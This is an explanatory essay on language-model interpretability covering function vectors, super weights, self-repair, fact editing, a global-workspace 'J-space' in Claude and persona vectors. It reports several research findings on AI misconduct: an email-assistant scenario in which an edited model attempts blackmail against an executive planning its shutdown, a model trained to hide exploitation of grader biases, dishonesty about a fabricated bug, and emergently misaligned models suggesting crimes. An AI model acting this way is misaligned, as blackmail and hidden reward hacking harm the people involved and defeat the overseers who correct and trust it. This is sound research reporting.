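Some of the best evidence for concentrated causes comes from a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model will usually continue with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for the part of the model that signals to the rest which task to perform.

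The researchers first recorded the average output of each attention head on prompts with correct examples. Then they scrambled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a clear task. On these scrambled prompts, they replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose. In GPT-J, a model with 448 attention heads, they picked the ten heads with the largest average effect across many tasks. They call the sum of these heads' average outputs for one task a *function vector*.

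They added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on both scrambled prompts and prompts with no examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including finding opposites, naming capital cities and translating English words into French.

| Model | No examples | With the vector | Scrambled examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
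| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began by asking what a given word means, it produced the word's opposite 1.5 per cent of the time. With the vector for opposites, it did so 55 per cent of the time. (These figures cover only questions that the model could already answer when it had ten correct examples.)

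A function vector starts a task without containing the procedure for doing it. Adding it in the late layers has much less effect, presumably because too few layers remain to compute the answer. Function vectors often contain information about the kind of word the task requires, but Todd and colleagues couldn't reproduce a vector's effect from that information alone, so the vector does more than make certain words likely.

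This is the closest thing to a controller among the cases so far. A small group of heads processes the examples in the prompt, and its combined output, a vector, determines which procedure the later layers carry out. Replacing the vector for opposites with the one for capitals changes the task. But the examples determine which vector the heads produce, so the heads keep no aim of their own, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they compare the outcomes of different tasks.

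Later work has found limits to this concentration. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They copied the activity at one token of a prompt containing examples of a task into a prompt without any. Copying it from the colon just before the answer usually made the model perform the task, but copying it from most other punctuation and labels did not. A probe could still identify the task at nearly every point in the prompt, so information about the task was widely spread, but only at certain tokens was it in a form that could make the model perform the task.

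The method also worked poorly on some tasks. With 32 examples in the prompt, the copied activity recovered less than half of the models' normal accuracy on two counting tasks. Li and colleagues concluded that models use more distributed representations when they must track a changing state or do several tasks in sequence. In a longer task, one vector may therefore start a single step without organising the whole task.

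*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes another way to find the attention heads involved. It ranks them by how much their output on a task's prompts differs from their usual output on ordinary text. This makes the search easier, but a head with unusual output may not affect the answer, so researchers still have to test its effect.

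### A weight that a model cannot lose

In the most extreme case, the cause of a behaviour is concentrated in a single weight. Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that removing one of the roughly seven billion weights in a Llama model made it produce nonsense and lowered its test scores to about the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did much less harm. They found similar weights in other models, usually only a handful in each.

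The weight is in a perceptron near the start of the network. It helps produce one extremely large number in the residual stream, and that number persists through most of the later layers. Without the weight, the model gives too much probability to common words such as "the". Restoring the large number by hand recovered only part of the lost performance.

Concentration alone doesn't show that this weight is a central controller. A house goes dark when its main fuse blows, but the fuse doesn't control which lamps are switched on. Removing a part shows whether the system needs it. To show that the part also controls what the system does, a researcher has to set it to different values and find that they produce different organised behaviours. Function vectors pass this test, since changing the vector changes the task.

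Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on the same sort of extremely large number in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Setting a few of these numbers to zero ruined the models, but fixing them at their average values made almost no difference. The model needs these numbers to be present, but they are nearly the same for every input, so they can't determine whether it translates a word or does addition.

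*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) suggests that this sort of arrangement keeps the model from mixing information between tokens too much. An attention head has to divide its attention among the available tokens even when none of them is useful, and large numbers at the first token help to draw the unused attention there. If this explanation is right, the loss is disastrous because it disturbs many heads at once, which could happen even if no part was directing them.

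### Damage that later layers make up for

Removing a part can also make it look less important than it is, because other parts may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Tom McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers, one at a time, from a language model with seven billion parameters while it completed factual sentences. A later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer as a result, and some late perceptrons that normally reduce the score of the leading answer reduced it by less.

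Suppose one attention layer adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, a later attention layer adds 1, and a late perceptron subtracts 1, for a total of 3. When a researcher removes the first layer, the second adds 2.5 and the perceptron subtracts only 0.2, for a total of 2.3. The total falls by only 0.7, although the removed layer had contributed 3, so anyone who looked only at the total would seriously underestimate what the layer normally does.

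The repair needs no supervisor to notice the damage and organise a response. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda traced part of the effect to a routine step that rescales the residual stream. If removing a head shrinks the stream from a length of 10 to a length of 8, dividing by the length makes every remaining contribution a quarter larger than if the length had stayed at 10. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of perceptron units that compensated by suppressing the answer less. The repair was usually incomplete but sometimes overshot, and it varied greatly between prompts. A Hopfield network also repairs a damaged memory without a supervisor, although by a different process.

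Self-repair suggests that the model has several pathways to the same answer, but they may not be equally important in normal use. A part that usually determines the answer could have a backup that becomes active only when that part is removed. Ablating a controller could therefore have only a small effect, and a large effect wouldn't show that the ablated part is a controller. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring what a part contributes before they remove it, and by removing its possible backups along with it.

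### Tracing a fact and changing it

Kevin Meng and colleagues argued in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that a language model's knowledge of a fact depends on a fairly specific place. In their method, *causal tracing*, the model first completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers then add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Finally, they restore the original activity at one token and one layer at a time to see where this brings "Seattle" back.

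Restoring the output of middle-layer perceptrons at the last token of the subject's name had a particularly strong effect. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that these perceptrons retrieve the fact. They then changed the weights of one such perceptron so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and this also affected its answers to differently worded questions.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) found almost no connection between how strong the tracing result for a fact is at a layer and how well editing the fact works there. The two should be closely related if tracing finds where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues could often edit a fact successfully in layers that tracing had marked as unimportant. Knowing which layer they edited helped them predict success, but knowing the tracing result for that fact added very little.

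The two findings are compatible because tracing tests where restoring activity is enough to recover an answer, while editing tests where changing weights is enough to replace it. Suppose a perceptron in layer 15 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle". An edit in layer 20 could add 6 to the score for "Portland", and the model would then answer "Portland" even though layer 15 still made its original contribution. In a network whose layers all add to the same stream, a successful edit shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that it normally does.

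Hase and colleagues' result removes one of the main reasons for thinking that a successful edit shows where a fact was stored, though it doesn't prove that facts are spread evenly through the model. Edits may also be less successful than they first appeared. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Wanli Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that editing methods did much worse when models had to answer ordinary questions in full than on the usual tests.

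The direction for refusal raises the same difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that finding one direction that steers refusal doesn't show that the model has no other way to represent it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by how much evidence they need. Showing that a feature is readable ranks near the bottom, and an account that correctly predicts the effects of changes it wasn't designed to explain ranks at the top. One prediction of this sort was that editing works best at the locations tracing identifies, which turned out to be wrong.

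## Whether language models have a shared workspace

Many parts can work together without a controller if they all read the same information. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain works partly in this way. In his *global workspace theory*, specialised processes, such as those for vision, language and movement, run side by side and mostly in isolation, but they share one small store. Anything that enters the store becomes available to all of them, so they can work together on a task that none is specialised for.

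Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, summarise the version of the theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. The store is a network of neurons whose long fibres link distant areas of the brain. It holds very little at once, which is why people who are concentrating on something else can fail to see a person in a gorilla costume. Entry is all or nothing. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity either spreads suddenly through the network (*ignition*) or dies away. A stimulus at the threshold causes ignition on some trials but not others. The processes that produce speech have access to the store, so people can usually report what is in it.

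A shared store is different from an agent that reads one. A workspace needs no inner viewer who understands everything in it, so it doesn't restart the homunculus regress. For example, passengers at a railway station use the departures board to find their platform, cleaners use it to find the train that has just come in, and café staff use it to see when a long delay calls for a second till. The board coordinates their work without anyone using it to give orders, and each reader needs to know only their own job. Dennett, who explained control by dividing it among simpler parts, described entry into such a store as "fame in the brain".

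But if a manager chose every entry on the board to send people where he wanted them, he would be controlling the station through it. In global workspace theory, the processes compete for entry, much as the demons in *Pandemonium* compete by shouting. Finding a shared store in a network therefore doesn't show whether competition or something more like a manager fills it.

### The Jacobian lens

Every transformer has a shared channel, the residual stream, but all of the model's information passes through it, so a workspace would have to be a small part of that information with a special role. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for one in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the idea that people can report what is in their workspace, and searched for patterns of activity that make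 a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures what happens after a tiny change to the residual stream at one token and one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the stream's final state, both at that token and at later ones. For tiny changes this relationship is linear, so a matrix called a Jacobian can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians from a thousand prompts:

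$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_t} \Big\rangle_{s \ge t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $z_s$ is its final state at token $s$ (the same token or a later one), and the angle brackets mean the average over prompts and pairs of tokens. To read the stream at layer $\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(x_t) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,x_t)\big)$$

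The function norm rescales the result, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The output is a ranked list of words that the current activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Each word has its own direction in the stream at each layer.

The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. Suppose that a small step along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in each of ten prompts. A step along another direction raises it by 2 in a prompt about webs and has no effect in the other nine. Within the prompt about webs, the second direction looks much more important, but the averages are 0.3 and 0.2, so the lens gives more weight to the first. (The numbers are illustrative.)

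The vocabulary contains more words than the stream has dimensions, so combining enough word directions could produce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of states made by adding positive amounts of only a few word directions, usually 25 at most. For example, in the pentagon of five directions in two units, combinations of two neighbouring directions cover the whole plane, but single directions cover only five lines running out from the centre.

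With the limit in place, the J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity at any layer. Its contents are readable only from a little over a third of the way through the network. In the last few layers, they are mostly the word the model is about to produce.

### Reporting a thought and holding one in mind

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space for five properties that people associate with conscious access: report, control on request, use in reasoning, use by many processes, and a limited role in routine work.

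In the first test, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly. When they swapped the amounts of activity along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, changing nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

That result alone is not surprising, because the lens picks directions for their effect on words. For a better comparison, the researchers estimated the model's whole representation of a concept without the lens. They recorded the model's activity when someone asked it about the concept and subtracted its average activity for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder, and made swaps of equal strength with each part.

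| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new word reached the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% |

When the researchers also held the relevant J-space contents fixed, the effect of the rest of the concept fell to zero. So the small part of a concept in the J-space accounts for nearly all of the concept's influence on what the model reports. The method itself produces some of this difference in influence, because it assigns whatever most directly promotes words to the J-space part. The other properties are better evidence of a workspace because the lens wasn't designed to find them.

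The second test was whether an instruction could change the contents. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the lens's list at several layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". In both cases, the model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

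This control is imperfect. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned. People show a similar effect when told not to think of a white bear. Mentioning a concept could also bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so some of what looks like deliberate control may be a response to the word.

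### Unspoken steps in reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but Gurnee and colleagues found it in the J-space. When they swapped it for "ant", the model answered 6. Such swaps produced the matching answer for 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

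Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". If the "spider" direction simply overlapped with the direction for "8", so that swapping the animal also swapped some of the answer, both swaps should work at the same depth.

The researchers repeated the comparison between the two parts of a concept, this time with intermediate steps. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space contents fixed. The remainder accounted for most of the variance, but it affected the answer largely by changing what later entered the J-space.

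The same happened with a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-space contained "fight" before the model began the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space changed the ending to "the morning light". The edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, as in the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The fourth property of a workspace is that several processes can use the same item. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the same edit changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the edit would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each type of question.

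The researchers tried 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, and most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the direction for a word like "three" might not match the model's representation of the number well. There is good evidence that many processes share one representation of a country, but not that they share one for every kind of concept.

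### What works without the workspace

The most informative experiments involve tasks that require the same information but use it differently. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
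| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the model still detected the French sentence that the researchers had inserted. They found the same pattern across eight passages. "Spanish" was in the J-space during every task, but the model depended on that representation only to report the language or reason from it. Other parts of the network must therefore keep their own information about the language.

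Sometimes information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. Language models track how many characters are in a line so they can break it in the right place. While the model was just continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and an edit that would have changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65.

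They also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Tasks fell into two groups.

| Little or no loss, even under the heaviest ablation | Fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step factual questions |
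| Finding an answer in a passage | Recalling trivia without options to choose from |
| Judging whether a review is positive | Summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

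Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as needing flexible reasoning. It isn't obvious in advance which tasks belong in which group, though. Translation, for example, could easily seem like a routine skill for a language model. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" could simply mean that a task doesn't need it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and so uninformative.

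Another experiment tested something closer to what people ordinarily call self-control. The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told to name either the country this suggested or a different one. Dehaene and Naccache report that after the "France" direction was removed from the early workspace layers, the model could still name France almost as well as before, but it failed about five times as often when told to name a different country. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

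Dehaene and Naccache compare the early layers' role to that of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold back a habitual response. The comparison seems fair, though limited. To avoid an answer deliberately, a system has to represent which answer to avoid, and the early J-space does that. But the experiment doesn't identify what combines this representation with the instruction and blocks the word.

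### The Assistant's point of view

A language model first learns to predict all kinds of text. *Post-training* then teaches it to reply as one character, the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude before and after this stage and found that the J-space existed before post-training, which changed its contents.

In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". Midway through that phrase, the J-space of the earlier model contained "pain", "now" and "feels", whether the dose was a standard 1,000 mg or a dangerous 8,000 mg. In the post-trained model, it contained "safe" for the lower dose, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. The post-trained model had begun to represent the Assistant's reaction while still processing the user's message.

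Some contents of the workspace seem to concern the Assistant's own behaviour. The researchers found out which option the model preferred in questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, then made its reply begin by choosing the other option. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, far more than in the model before post-training. Yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the forced option, so the presence of "BUT" in the workspace, whatever it represents, usually wasn't enough to change which side the model argued for.

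The researchers also told the model not to think about something while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared anyway, and "damn" also appeared in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent before post-training. Gurnee and colleagues say it is speculative to interpret this as the model noticing its own failure, because they haven't shown that the failure, and not just the instruction, produces the word.

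### How close the parallel with the brain is

Anthropic published three invited commentaries with the research. Dehaene and Naccache are the most enthusiastic about the parallel, and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They point out that the J-space is reportable and selective, and has unusually wide connections to the rest of the network. They also find it important that the J-space emerged from training without anyone designing it, which suggests to them that brains and language models may have arrived at the same solution for flexible reasoning.

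They also list several differences. Their theory predicts that the brain has workspace neurons whose shape and location suit them to that role. The J-space has no units of its own, because the units that represent its directions also represent other things. Loops between brain areas also keep the brain's workspace active, even at rest, whereas a transformer passes activity through its layers once per token. The transformer's many layers and its ability to read its own output may partly serve the same function as these loops.

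Ignition is harder to assess. An early draft of the research had no test of it, so Dehaene and Naccache proposed some, and Gurnee and colleagues later ran a similar one. They gave the model sentences in which they had replaced one word's input vector with a blend of the vectors for two countries, and they varied the proportions. In the early layers, the model's activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From the layer where the workspace begins, it stayed close to the activity for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This looks like ignition, but it occurred in the model's activity as a whole as well as in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues still think it is unclear whether it matches the process in the brain.

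The J-space typically has about 25 active word directions, while people can hold only three or four items in mind. These figures overstate the difference in capacity, because many of the directions belong to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, the J-space soon contained almost all 80 animals on the list, including ones the model hadn't reached yet, so it seems to have been representing the category. After the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

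Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, are more cautious. Butlin and colleagues separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- A *privileged set*: some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- A *privileged stream*: these representations also belong together, because they share mechanisms that control what enters and what happens next.
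- A *full workspace*: the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts its contents to all of them.

A model could have a privileged set of representations without having a stream. Butlin and colleagues give the example that some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with separate mechanisms for each. They think the evidence for a privileged set is strong. They see signs of a stream but aren't convinced, and they note that nobody has found the separate modules that the full theory requires.

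Butlin and colleagues also warn that the wide influence of J-space directions might partly reflect how the researchers found them. The lens selects directions with large effects on the output, so these are likely to have large effects inside the network too. The best evidence of a shared mechanism comes from a small group of attention heads, 1 per cent of those in the workspace layers, that copy J-space contents from token to token. In one experiment, the researchers added a concept to the model's activity and asked the model whether it detected anything. Removing these heads cut the rate at which it reported the concept from 54 to 9 per cent, while removing random heads caused no similar drop. Butlin and colleagues would still like to see heads that carry the contents more completely, because the reported averages could come from heads that each handle only a fragment.

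The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models. It includes an independent replication on the openly available model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda says he and his collaborators reproduced the core claims, but their results were mixed.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
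| Tracing and changing an intermediate step in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Changing the intermediate step in two-step factual questions | Some effect, but changing the answer directly worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The two-step result does not exclude the explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out in Claude. If the directions for France and Paris are closely related in Qwen, changing "France" could work just by slightly changing "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that the failures might reflect mistakes in the replication or a less capable model. The lens seems to find unspoken concepts in another company's model, but the evidence that this model reasons with them is much weaker than for Claude.

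Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results. He argues that when a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which of them will be needed. If many later parts of the model might use a fact, it is efficient to store it in the same format for all of them. He gives no strong opinion on whether this space is analogous to a global workspace. None of this research establishes whether a language model feels anything, as Anthropic itself says.

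### How much like a controller it is

The J-space has some of the access expected of a controller. It contains results from many kinds of processing, and many parts of the network use them. Its access is incomplete, since most of what the model represents stays outside the J-space.

Suppressing the J-space severely damages tasks that combine several steps but leaves many separate skills intact. The J-space therefore also seems to pass the test for concentrated control, though this pattern of damage can't distinguish a controller from a shared store. A system that lost its controller should show this pattern, but so would a team of equals who lost their only shared notebook, because they could still do their own jobs but couldn't pass on their results.

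The evidence on selection is more suggestive. In one experiment, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch. By the end of the prompt, the J-space contained words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping one for the other there reversed the model's choice. The J-space can therefore contain a decision that the rest of the network carries out. Nobody has shown that the model reached the decision by comparing the outcomes of A and B, or that it made any such comparison in the J-space.

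The contents of the J-space may also affect more serious choices. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and reads that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words of this kind, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Nanda objects that the edit may simply have stopped the model from writing that the scenario was a test, which would have changed what it wrote next. The model wrote this in 71 per cent of runs before the edit and 3 per cent after, so the experiment can't show whether the blackmail resulted directly from the change to the J-space or from the change in what the model wrote.

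Constancy of aim is the mark that the J-space shows least clearly, because its contents change quickly with the topic. One exception is a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the automatic graders used in training and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space at the start of its replies to all sorts of questions, even "What is 17 times 23?", but never did so in a comparison model without the hidden aim. But the J-space doesn't preserve these words from one conversation to the next. The weights put them there each time, so the weights keep the aim constant.

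### What decides its contents

If one part of the network determined what entered the J-space, that part would be a much better candidate for a controller than the J-space itself. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism, but they know some of the things that influence what enters. A question can bring in a line's length or the name of a verb tense, a new topic replaces the old one, and post-training adds the Assistant's reactions.

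The researchers also used training to change the workspace's contents. They took unfinished tasks, added a request to stop and reflect, and trained Haiku 4.5 to respond by discussing relevant ethical principles. When they later tested it on tasks without that request, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in its J-space than before. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test where it had to report on work that included a fabricated bug, and removing the directions for the new words raised the score to 0.22. In a second test, of deception in professional roles, removing the directions reversed only part of the improvement. Training can therefore affect behaviour by changing what enters the workspace, although this doesn't explain how those words come to appear at the right moment.

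Nanda and his collaborators found a hint that the workspace may also contain something like instructions. When Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, such as a pun or a line of verse without context, the lens often showed Chinese tokens for "what does this mean". Subtracting the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The researchers suggest that the tokens represent a decision to work out what kind of text the sentence is. That would make them similar to function vectors, which also start a procedure without containing it. The result is preliminary. Merely removing the directions had little effect, and subtracting them may have impaired the model more generally.

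Researchers could study how content enters the J-space by tracing which attention heads and perceptrons write to it, and then removing them. If the same small group determined the contents across reasoning, translation and verse, that group would be worth testing for the other marks of a controller. If different components wrote to the J-space in each task, and they inhibited one another as the path channels do in the Sokoban network, competition would be enough to explain what enters.

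## Whether one persona or goal directs a language model

People often explain a chatbot's behaviour by its character. If Claude is honest and patient when helping with a tax form, they expect it to be honest and patient when asked about a rash, and they don't expect it to help with a burglary. These predictions usually hold, although the tasks have little in common. Researchers call a stable character of this kind a *persona*.

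If a persona produced the model's behaviour, it would be a strong candidate for a controller, because it would shape what the model does in every task according to one set of aims. But "persona" could be only a convenient summary of what many separate mechanisms do.

### What it would mean for a persona to be in charge

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, so predicting behaviour requires both the persona and the situation.

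Representing personas helps a model predict text, because knowing who is speaking makes the next word easier to guess. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters for this reason, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. Their proposal would explain some behaviour that nobody trained for. For example, Claude told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie, according to Anthropic's short public version of the paper, *The persona selection model*.

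*R²A* (2026) turns the idea into an equation. In simplified form, it is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z q(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response and $z$ is a persona. The term $q(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the model adopts persona $z$, and $P(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that this persona gives response $y$. Suppose a user asks for quick ways to make money. A helpful persona suggests a crime 0.1 per cent of the time and a malicious one 60 per cent of the time. If the model adopts the malicious persona with probability 0.01, it suggests a crime in about 0.7 per cent of its answers. Raising that probability to 0.4 raises the figure to about 24 per cent, even though neither persona has changed. (The numbers are illustrative.)

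*R²A* says explicitly that the equation describes the model's behaviour and does not require one module to select a persona and another to act it out. So the equation could be accurate whether or not the model has a controller. "Rush hour" predicts full trains, slow buses and crowded pavements, although nobody organises it. A railway timetable also predicts what happens at hundreds of stations, but train drivers do follow it.

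If a persona is more like a central controller, changing one thing inside the model should change its behaviour in many unrelated tasks, in ways that fit the character. If it is more like the combined result of many separate processes, researchers should have to change each kind of behaviour separately.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Striking evidence for a common cause came from an unexpected result of training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained models that were already helpful assistants on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't occur when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the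 insecure code as educational.

The educational version is the more informative comparison, because the model still learned to write insecure code and only the sort of character who would write it differed. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is careful and not malicious, and that a careful assistant slips a flaw into 5 per cent of its programs while a malicious one does so in 90 per cent. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 18. The probability of malice rises from 1 per cent to 15 per cent after one example, 77 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. But if a teacher asked for a flawed program, either character would supply it, so the odds would stay the same.

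Without carrying out this calculation, training adjusts weights to make the example answers more likely, and strengthening a malicious persona is one way to do this. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI give essentially this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found the same effect after training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when they trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, which only gave it a score for each answer. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

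To look for the cause, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, each with its own direction. Of the 2.1 million features, they took the thousand whose activity rose most after the bad training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that affected misconduct most. The strongest feature normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models made them behave better. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

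Retraining results give some support to both sides. Retraining the insecure-code model on fewer than 200 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Retraining it on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, which is hard to explain unless conduct in different fields has a shared cause. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the coding habit seems to be partly separate from the character.

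The "malicious persona" is also made up of several features. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without reducing its factual accuracy, while steering it with a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on different kinds of bad data misbehaved in different ways, and no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any one feature. Wang and colleagues say they understand little about how the features combine.

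Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, later found similar features in four open models. Steering with one feature could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62 per cent of its answers. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training on stories can give the Assistant traits from the characters it resembles, even when the stories are only about humans and give no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. We wouldn't expect this from a collection of independent habits, each learned for its own task.

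### Directions for character traits

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a simpler way to find directions for character in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their method starts from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the *persona vector* is the difference between the two groups' average activity:

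$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Researchers can steer a model with this vector, or monitor the model by measuring activity along it. *Story Imprinting* summarises the evidence that vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy track and control the changes that prompts and further training cause. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in a model's pretraining still steer the finished model, so post-training seems to adjust these traits rather than create them.

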